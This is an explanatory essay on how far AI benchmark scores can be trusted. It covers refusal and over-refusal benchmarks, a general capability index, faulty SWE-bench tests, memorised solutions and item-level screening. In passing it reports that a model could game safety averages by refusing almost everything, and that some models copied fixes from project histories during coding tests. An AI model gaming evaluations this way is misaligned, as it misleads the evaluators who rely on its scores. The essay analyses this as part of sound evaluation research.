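HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. This agrees with what Desai and colleagues found about refusal and over-refusal in a different set of models. An average over all eight benchmarks would therefore be misleading, because it would count refusal several times and a model could raise its score by refusing almost everything.

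The other two factors are harder to interpret because they match how the benchmarks are scored at least as well as what they test. All four benchmarks judged by a language model are on the first factor, and both benchmarks scored by phrase matching are on the third. By content, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer should be grouped with HarmBench, since all three test whether models refuse harmful requests. "Contextual harm" may partly reflect how phrase matching treats certain styles of refusal. Eight benchmarks are too few to tell, and according to the study, its factor names are not validated constructs. A simple check would be to rescore the existing AdvBench answers with a language model and see whether the benchmark moves to the first factor.

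Desai and colleagues did something like this for four of their benchmarks, replacing the judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama 3.3 70B. None of their main results changed much. This rules out the quirks of one judge as the explanation, but the results could still depend on using a language model as the judge.

### What a correlation between rankings can rule out

Correlations are limited evidence of what BBQ measures, because an ideal bias benchmark could also have BBQ accuracy's relabelling statistic of 0.15. Suppose a benchmark ranks models perfectly by how unbiased they are, and less biased models also tend to reason better, with a correlation of 0.5, because the same developers work on both. Suppose too that existing reasoning benchmarks are good, with a correlation of 0.9 with true reasoning ability, and that the other bias benchmarks are poor, with a correlation of only 0.3 with true bias. If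 these benchmarks' errors are unrelated to anything else, the ideal benchmark has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with the reasoning benchmarks and 0.3 with the other bias benchmarks, which gives it a relabelling statistic of 0.15.

So the statistic alone can't show that BBQ accuracy is mislabelled. A benchmark may agree poorly with other bias benchmarks because the others are wrong, and the weak agreement among them makes this plausible. The correlation with reasoning could also be due to which models were tested. In a primary school, children with larger feet read better because they are older. Similarly, models differ in size and release date, and newer, larger models are better at many unrelated things.

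Low correlations are more conclusive. If two benchmarks each have a correlation of λ with the same trait, the correlation between them can't be lower than

λ² − (1 − λ²) = 2λ² − 1

however their errors are related. With λ = 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. Two benchmarks whose rankings are unrelated can't both have a correlation above 0.71 with any single trait. For many pairs of bias benchmarks, then, at least one of the two is a poor measure of bias in general, or there is no such single thing to measure. (The correlations are estimates from 53 models, many of them from the same families, so this applies to clear cases and not to borderline ones.)

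Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly even when individual responses show differences between them. CALM, a bias benchmark, has a rank correlation of 0.57 with a reasoning test in which models judge whether two database entries describe the same thing. But giving the models separate traits for the two benchmarks raises the AUC by 0.063, as much as for the average pair of a refusal and an over-refusal benchmark. Desai and colleagues report this disagreement and treat neither analysis as decisive. One weakness of the response analysis is that it assumes all items discriminate equally well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this assumption and rejected it for all eight of its benchmarks.

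The items themselves are the best evidence about BBQ accuracy, because a model can obviously fail them through poor reasoning. The correlations make it plausible that this happens often enough to affect the ranking. One could test this directly by adding control items in which no stereotype applies, such as one about two women, Maria and Anna, who go to the gym together. A model that names one of them reasons poorly, whatever its biases. If it makes as many mistakes about Maria and Anna as about Maria and John, and picks Maria as often as John, its errors on the original items are no evidence of bias.

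## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with different labels rank language models about as similarly as benchmarks with the same label. Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, point the same way. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between two of them was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories had a median of 0.68. (Another passage on the same page gives these two medians the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

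When rankings agree this well, one number per model could replace all the scores. Epoch AI calculates such a number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), and compares it to an IQ test. Psychologists have argued about what such a number means for people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) connects Spearman's *g* to claims about artificial general intelligence, with AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. The dispute also applies to AI models, because one ability may raise all their scores, or many abilities may tend to rise together.

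### From many benchmarks to one number

Most AI models have taken only a few benchmarks. When Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the possible combinations. A simple average would favour models that had taken easy benchmarks, so they used the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

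expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here the AI model's capability C takes the place of θ, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose that all slopes are 1, and that model X took only an easy benchmark and scored 50%, while model Z took only a hard one and scored 50%. Model Y took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Y is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one, which puts Z 4 units above X. The formula then predicts that Z would score 98% on the easy benchmark and that X would score 2% on the hard one.

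Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. A model needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near either end reveal little about its capability. The calculation does not use the model's size, release date or developer.

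As with θ, the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 an ECI of 150. Epoch AI says a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the logistic curve having the right shape. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others without changing the order of the models. Claims that progress is steady or accelerating therefore depend more on the choice of curve than claims about which model is ahead.

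An ECI can be converted back into an expected score on each benchmark. For example, Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 to both ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so scores rise more steeply with ECI on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

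On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models (R² = 0.71), though the fit had already used most of the scores being predicted. They also predicted the time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR estimates. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and its R² on the rest was 0.85. Using GPQA Diamond scores alone instead of capability gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for 18 single benchmarks was 0.62.

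This is good evidence that the index is useful for prediction, but weaker evidence that it measures one ability, because capability and time horizon have both risen over the years, and any two rising quantities will correlate. Predicting differences between models released in the same month would be a harder test.

### What remains is partly "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a *principal component analysis* of nearly the same data. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, accounted for about half of the variance. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of all kinds, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI interprets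 this component as general capability.

To test how many other components were significant, Epoch AI compared their sizes with those of components in random data. Only one more was borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models. The five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models.

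The remaining components looked like noise, but an analysis of these data could easily miss real abilities. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from five similar models. This probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because a filled-in score won't reflect a model's unusual weakness. An ability that matters for only one or two benchmarks would also produce a small component, even if it were important to users.

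Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for particular subjects. These keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in one subject, such as mathematics (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models tend to score above their general ECI on software engineering and below it on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the Math ECIs of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECIs.

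Because of these deviations, adding more software benchmarks to Epoch AI's general index would probably raise Claude models relative to others, even though no model had changed. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it roughly twice the weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The general index also gives almost no weight to cybersecurity because it contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a cyber version.

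The deviations also mean that scores are not locally independent given the ECI. A Claude model that scores higher than the ECI predicts on one coding benchmark will tend to do so on another. The published uncertainty intervals are calculated as if these deviations were independent, so they are presumably too narrow.

### Three explanations for the same correlations

A large first component doesn't show that there is a general ability. Suppose many AI models take four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in coding. Scores correlate at 0.64 between benchmarks in the same subject and at 0.48 between benchmarks in different subjects. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly.

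One possibility is that there are two abilities, mathematics and coding, which correlate at 0.75, and that each benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the ability it tests.

Another possibility is that a general ability affects all four benchmarks with a weight of 0.693, and that two specific abilities, one for mathematics and one for coding, each affect their own two benchmarks with a weight of 0.4. The specific abilities would be unrelated to each other and to the general ability.

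There may instead be 224 small, unrelated skills, with each benchmark score the sum of 100 of them. All four benchmarks use the same 48 skills, the two mathematics benchmarks share 16 more, the two coding benchmarks share a different 16, and each benchmark has 36 of its own. If the skills vary equally, the correlation between two benchmarks is the fraction of their skills that they share.

| Explanation | Correlation within a subject | Correlation between subjects |
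|---|---|---|
| Two correlated abilities | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| A general ability and two special ones | 0.693² + 0.4² = 0.64 | 0.693² = 0.48 |
| 224 unrelated skills | (48 + 16)/100 = 0.64 | 48/100 = 0.48 |

In all three cases, a principal component analysis would find a first component that has equal positive weights and explains 65% of the variance. If the scores are normally distributed, their correlations contain all the relevant information, so testing more models on the same four benchmarks wouldn't help tell the cases apart. A "general factor" would appear even in the last case, where it is only the sum of 48 unrelated skills that every benchmark needs.

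With four or more subjects, evaluators could rule out a single general ability if the correlations between subjects formed a pattern that one ability can't produce. But they couldn't confirm a general ability this way, because several correlated abilities can reproduce any pattern that it produces.

Epoch AI describes a similar ambiguity using two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

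The history of AI has examples that fit each world. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Then language models that had learned only to predict the next word of web text started beating specialised systems at many language tasks, which looks more like the deep world. Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI rightly doesn't consider this very strong evidence, because a general ability could exist alongside specialised ones.

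### Age and size as common causes

The correlation of 0.75 between mathematics and coding ability in the example could come from release dates alone. Suppose release dates are evenly spread and both abilities improve steadily over time, but the two are unrelated among models released at the same time. If each ability rises over the whole period by six times its standard deviation among models of the same date, the correlation across all the models is 0.75.

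Epoch AI warns that its correlations between benchmarks depend partly on which models the benchmarks cover. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

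The general factor may also track model size, usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found that the largest of their three factors, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Their study is now mostly of historical interest. It covered only 29 models, released between June 2021 and January 2023, and its statistical fit was poor by the usual standards of social science.

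*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a later, larger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) of 591 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They looked for abilities that psychologists distinguish in humans, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't fit these to the data. Instead they found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, and a smaller one for reading, writing and knowledge. Model size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor.

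The factor could be an ability even if it correlates highly with model size. Years of schooling raise children's reading ability, but that doesn't mean reading tests measure only schooling. If larger models are more able because they are larger, a good measure of ability should correlate with size. The correlation would still be a problem, because greater size could improve many separate skills at once, which would create a general factor without any general ability.

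### Separating size, ability and error

Ryan Kearns, the author of *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, thinks that earlier studies mistook size for a capability. He proposes a *structured capabilities model*, which gives size, capability and measurement error separate places. It has two steps:

capability = w × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error

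Each AI model has a value for each of several capabilities. The weight w is how strongly size influences a capability, and the remainder is whatever size doesn't explain. A loading is how much a capability matters for a task. The error term covers quirks of a single task, such as an odd answer format that some models handle badly. The transformation corrects for guessing and makes the S-shaped relation between capability and score linear.

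Ordinary factor analysis uses only the second step, usually without the transformation, so it has no separate term for model size. Kearns's other comparison is with the *observational scaling laws* of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). These laws predict performance on new tasks from principal components, which have no error term, so a quirk of one task can end up in the estimated capabilities.

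Kearns applied all of these to the leaderboard results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that model size predicts, the average was still 0.48, so most of the agreement between tasks remained.

In the factor analyses, he allowed for five factors. These are the two largest in three of the versions, with their shares of the variance that the factors explain together:

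| Version | Largest factor | Next largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41% | 36% |

In Kearns's table, the dominant factor breaks up when he transforms the scores, and adding size afterwards changes almost nothing. The table therefore doesn't support his conclusion that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. A better conclusion is that whether one factor appears dominant depends on the assumed shape of the relation between capability and score.

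The factors in the full version make some sense. The largest matters most for counting and simple parsing, and the next for sarcasm, causal judgement and similar tasks. A third, with 14%, matters for tasks that require tracking several steps, and is high mostly in the largest models. But each factor starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before it, so they may partly be easy, medium and hard levels of one ability. If the transformation doesn't exactly match the true curve, a single ability can appear as several factors.

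Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against the number of parameters in the statistical model. For the transformed scores, the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, fell from 222,038 to 218,743. This is evidence that size helps explain the scores, which was already fairly clear. Measures of absolute fit got slightly worse. The sample also contains less information than 4,395 independent models would, because many entries on such leaderboards are modified copies of the same few models. Ilić and Gignac had reduced 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason.

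Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predict scores. He withheld one task at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to learn how they relate to the capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared errors, on the transformed scale, were 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

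The advantage of structured capabilities over principal components is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and about 70% of the gap in the averages comes from a single task, Temporal sequences. Structured capabilities did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if each method were equally likely to win each task, they would win at least 12 tasks 18% of the time. The comparison with size is much clearer, because size alone was the worst predictor on all 19 tasks. The components and capabilities therefore measure more than the number of parameters.

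That leaves other causes that the tasks share. Parameter count is a crude measure of training effort, since models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. All 19 tasks are also multiple-choice, so skill at that format could raise every score. The error terms wouldn't account for this, because they are separate for each task. Kearns acknowledges the limits of multiple choice and doesn't claim to have shown that the capabilities cause the scores.

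### What training on one skill could decide

The general factor is plausibly a real ability. It turns up in different collections of models and benchmarks, and it predicts results not used to estimate it better than model size does. Some ability should carry over between tasks, since following instructions and keeping track of a long argument help with almost everything. The ECI is probably a better rough guide to how good a new model is than any single benchmark.

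Treating the ECI as a summary of benchmark scores, rather than a measure of one general ability, is also reasonable. The number depends on which models and benchmarks Epoch AI includes, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Developers can also optimise for popular benchmarks, which would raise the number without a matching gain elsewhere. A summary can still predict well as long as developers keep improving everything together, but the two readings lead to different predictions if a developer improves only some abilities.

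An intervention could therefore provide evidence that more correlations can't. On the causal definition of validity, the ECI measures a general ability only if such an ability causes the differences in scores. Suppose a developer trains a copy of a model further on mathematics alone, until its scores on both mathematics benchmarks in the example rise by half a standard deviation. If the training worked entirely through a general ability, the coding scores should rise by as much. If it improved only a separate mathematical ability, the coding scores shouldn't rise at all, even though the correlation between mathematical and coding ability across models is 0.75.

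A single result of this kind wouldn't settle whether the scores reflect one general ability. If coding didn't improve, there might still be a general ability that this training didn't affect. If coding did improve, mathematics and coding might merely share some skills, as in the example with 224 skills.

A more informative test would be to train many copies of a model, each on a different skill, and compare their gains on tasks they were not trained on. If there is one general ability, and training affects the untrained tasks only through it, the gains should be in the same proportions for every copy. Tasks that depend more on the general ability should gain more, whichever skill the developer trained. If the tasks instead draw on overlapping skills, the tasks that gain most should vary with the skill trained. For example, training on mathematics might help coding but not translation, while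 training on stories might help translation but not coding.

As a control, the developer would need to give some copies the same amount of extra training on a mixture of ordinary text, to show how much extra training helps regardless of its content. The mathematics texts shouldn't contain computer code. The tests should include both multiple-choice and free answers, because if they were all multiple-choice, a model that had only become better at choosing between options would appear to have improved at everything.

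## SWE-bench Verified: faulty grading and remembered solutions

The Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated on the assumption that the benchmark scores that go into it are valid. In 2026 OpenAI re-examined individual items of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, to check whether its scores could be trusted. It found tests that reject correct solutions, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

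Each item begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature posted on the code-sharing website GitHub. SWE-bench uses issues that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already fixed. The AI system receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a *patch*. A program then applies the patch and runs tests that the system never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others passed before the fix and are run again to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The system gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

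The developers who made the original fix wrote these tests to confirm that their own change worked, not to grade other people's solutions, so the tests may check details that another correct fix would handle differently. To remove items with this problem, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 items. In August 2024 it released the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified, describing them as "verified to be non-problematic".

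### Tests that reject correct patches

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI audited the 138 items that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 independent runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%).

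In 49 of these items, the tests were too narrow because they required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, one issue is a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to take account of type hints. The tests import get_annotation, a function from the original developer's fix that the issue doesn't mention. A patch that fully resolves the issue but gives its function another name fails before the tests have checked anything. In another 26 items, the tests were too wide. In one, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues at once, and the system is shown only one of them but is tested on all three. The remaining seven items had other problems.

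The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 items from those a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason a strong model fails. If the other 362 items were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. Even that would matter near the top of the scale, because a system that solved every sound item and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

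Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for over-strict tests in all 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and tests for each item and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged an item if both models answered no. On 206 items whose status was known from earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across all 500, it flagged 117 items, or 23%.

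The top 30 submissions to the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged items on average, and 88% of the others. So about 64% of their failures were on the flagged items, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark. A sample of items chosen because models failed them, like OpenAI's, should therefore contain far more faulty items than a random one.

A language model can be wrong about whether a test is too strict, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements in question and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. Because loosening any test lets some wrong patches through, they also had the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, as a control, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. Most of the control passes came from five items. In four of the five, the patches they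 inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. If all of the 61% were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 items.

This supports OpenAI's conclusion but isn't fully independent of it. More than half of the items that Aggarwal and Hu used as known examples of over-strict tests came from OpenAI's 2024 annotations. Claude Opus 5.5 both judged the tests and loosened them. Aggarwal and Hu also checked the benchmark as a whole and did not review each of OpenAI's 138 verdicts.

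Tests can also be too lax. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites Yu and colleagues' finding that 5.2% of the items in SWE-bench Verified have insufficient tests. Aggarwal and Hu report that stronger tests from a later project, SWE-ABS, rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. So the published scores are too low on some items and too high on others, and it isn't obvious which error is larger.

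### The replacement was faulty too

In February OpenAI advised other developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. This is a harder benchmark of the same kind, with 731 public items. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted this advice and estimated that about 30% of those items were broken.

An automated filter screened all 731 items and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents that could run the code examined these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per item, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The true share could be higher, since nobody looked closely at the other 445 items. Some of the broken items have lax tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

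Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the public items as over-strict, but they had no Pro items known to be sound, so they couldn't measure false alarms on that benchmark. Scale AI, which made SWE-Bench Pro, has also reviewed it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing or removing 480 of the 731 items (66%). That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes 223 items where they changed only the grading files, for example to stop the grader from running unrelated tests. In 156 items (21%), the main fault was that the instructions left out or contradicted something the tests checked.

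Dan and colleagues checked their repairs to the instructions well. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original item nor its fix, wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone, and they kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining items. Some of this score may be due to how they found the faults, since for part of the review they examined failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Repairing or removing items because of those failures favours those two models.

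OpenAI's models take these tests, so the company benefits when a failure is blamed on the benchmark, while Scale AI presumably wants people to keep using its benchmark. Because these interests conflict, it is quite convincing that both companies found so many faults, even though they counted different things.

### Solutions from the training data

The issues in SWE-bench and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One item's tests require a new parameter called edit_only in Django, a framework for building websites, but the issue doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Django did add it in that version, so the model's training data apparently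 covered the project's later history.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every item over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out whatever they had memorised. All three reproduced details of some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the fix when given only an item's identifier.

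GPT-5 could see the fix while it questioned the models, so it could have given the answer away. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 items each model could reproduce. Its description would fit a model that had memorised ten of them as well as one that had memorised 400. A model that can recite a fix after persistent questioning also won't necessarily use it in a normal test.

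### What the two faults do to the evidence

Over-strict tests make failures less informative, and memorised fixes make successes less informative. In the logic puzzle example, where an able system succeeds with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratios were 3 for a success and 7 for a failure. Now let m be the chance that the system has memorised the fix, and suppose that a memorised fix always passes. The ratio for a success becomes

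(m + 0.9(1 − m)) / (m + 0.3(1 − m))

If m, the probability that the system has memorised the fix, is 0.2, the likelihood ratio for a success is 0.92/0.44, or about 2.1. If m is 0.9, the ratio is 0.99/0.93, or about 1.06, and a success is almost no evidence of ability. The ratio for a failure stays at 7, because a system that fails can't have memorised the fix.

For faulty tests, let f be the chance that the tests reject every patch, however good. The ratio for a failure becomes

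(f + 0.7(1 − f)) / (f + 0.1(1 − f))

A success keeps its ratio of 3, because the tests evidently don't reject everything.

| Situation | Success, in favour of "able" | Failure, in favour of "weak" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tests, nothing memorised | 3 | 7 |
| 20% chance that the tests reject everything | 3 | 2.7 |
| 60% chance that the tests reject everything | 3 | 1.4 |
| 20% chance that the system memorised the fix | 2.1 | 7 |
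| 90% chance that the system memorised the fix | 1.06 | 7 |

OpenAI's 138 items would fall roughly in the 60% row if their faulty tests rejected every patch. The table uses the same m and f for able and weak systems, but newer models may have memorised more than older ones. A comparison between them would then confuse ability with exposure to the solutions.

If an item has both faults, a success may mainly be evidence of memorisation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has memorised the original fix, and that a system which can fix the problem but hasn't seen that fix would choose the function name the tests require one time in twenty. After a success, the chance that the system memorised the fix is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. But if the surrounding code makes the name fairly obvious, so that half of all independent fixes would use it, the chance is only 33%. Aggarwal and Hu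 likewise write that a system which passes such a test may have guessed the detail, inferred it from the code or recalled it. GPT-5.2's 31 successes are therefore good evidence of contamination, but conclusive only where its reasoning shows that it recalled the detail.

(A system can also look up the fix during the test, which makes its success just as uninformative. As The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.)

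### Finding faulty items from the answers

Expert review is slow and expensive. If evaluators record which items each model got right, not just total scores, they can send experts only the items with odd statistics. The usual warning sign is a low or negative correlation between an item and the rest of the test. A wrong answer key can make the correlation negative, because strong models are marked wrong for choosing the correct answer while weak models sometimes pick the keyed option by chance.

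The items below are invented. Half of the models are strong and half are weak, and the last column is the correlation between passing the item and being a strong model. On a long test, where the total score clearly separates strong models from weak ones, this correlation is about the same as the item's correlation with the rest of the test.

| Item | Strong models that pass | Weak models that pass | Correlation |
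|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item | 90% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Four options, wrong answer key | 2% | 25% | −0.34 |
| Over-strict tests | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Over-strict tests, some strong models memorised the fix | 40% | 0% | 0.50 |

The method catches the wrong answer key but has trouble detecting over-strict tests. If no model passes such a test, the item looks the same as one that is too hard. If some strong models pass because they have memorised the fix, it looks like a good, difficult item.

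Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed this approach into a screening procedure. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If the average contains all the information in the answers about a model's ability, then the Rasch model must hold, and under the Rasch model no two items can be negatively correlated. Weaker assumptions also rule out negative correlations. Under local independence, two items are correlated only because both depend on ability, so the correlation can't be negative if higher ability makes success more likely on both. If an item is negatively correlated with the others, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, and a faulty answer key or grader is an obvious possible cause.

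For each item, Truong and colleagues calculated the average *tetrachoric correlation* with the other items. This is the estimated correlation between two hidden, normally distributed quantities, one for each item, where a model answers an item correctly if the quantity for that item is above a threshold. They applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Knowledgeable reviewers, such as doctors for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam, then examined the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty.

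Some of the faults were in the grading. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for a price in dollars, and the grader accepted $7 but not $7.00. Other faults were in the wording. An item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses heavy slang to ask for a story that stereotypes a South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. Such faults can change rankings a lot. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on GSM8K after the reviewers corrected the benchmark.

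The 84% is the best of nine results, and it should be compared with the share of faulty questions one would find without the statistics. About 30 of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, which were not chosen for looking suspicious, were faulty, nearly all because of the grader. Precision also doesn't count the faults that a method misses. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K items as invalid, and none of the three statistics that Truong and colleagues tried found all of them.

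The screening works better with more models from more organisations, because a fault can stay hidden if the models are too similar. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Sound items can look suspicious if a benchmark measures more than one trait. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too, so if a benchmark consists mostly of harmful requests, a sound item that rewards answering a harmless one could correlate negatively with the rest.

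### An archive of item-level results

All of this requires item-level results, which evaluators seldom publish in a form that others can combine. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should, and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Coverage is uneven, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

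As a demonstration, the paper correlates models' results on each of 567 MMLU questions with their scores on the remaining questions, using 66 models from before November 2023. One question had a correlation of 0.84. An earlier version of the paper, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gives correlations of −0.07 and −0.45 for two others. Some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these two. The paper also examines 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with expert-reviewed questions, and finds fewer low correlations, but still some.

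The archive can also reveal a problem shared by a whole group of items. One task in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, describes which animals are afraid of which and asks what one of them is afraid of. The paper divided about 1,000 of these items into three groups according to how the models' results varied together, and the groups matched the answers. One contained only items with the answer "sheep", another had 326 items with the answer "wolf" and three with other answers, and the third was almost entirely "mouse" and "cat". The models therefore differed partly in which animal they tended to name, not only in their ability to make deductions. Reading any one of these items would not reveal this, because each is a reasonable puzzle.

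### Contamination that affects every item

These statistics compare items with each other, so they can miss a fault that all the items share. Suppose that equally able models would each solve half of a benchmark's items, but half of the models have trained on the benchmark and solve 90%. Each item then has a correlation of about 0.44 with the rest of the test, even though the benchmark measures only exposure, like the benchmark copied from a tutorial website. A new item added to the benchmark that none of the models had seen would have a correlation of about zero, so the screening would flag the only sound item as faulty.

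Contamination is easier to detect if it affects only some items or starts at a known time. Psychometricians who reuse test items watch for changes in each item's statistics, which Jiang and colleagues mention as a way to flag leaks. An item that suddenly becomes much easier, while similar items don't, has probably leaked. This method doesn't help with SWE-bench if the fixes were already in the training data when the first models were tested.

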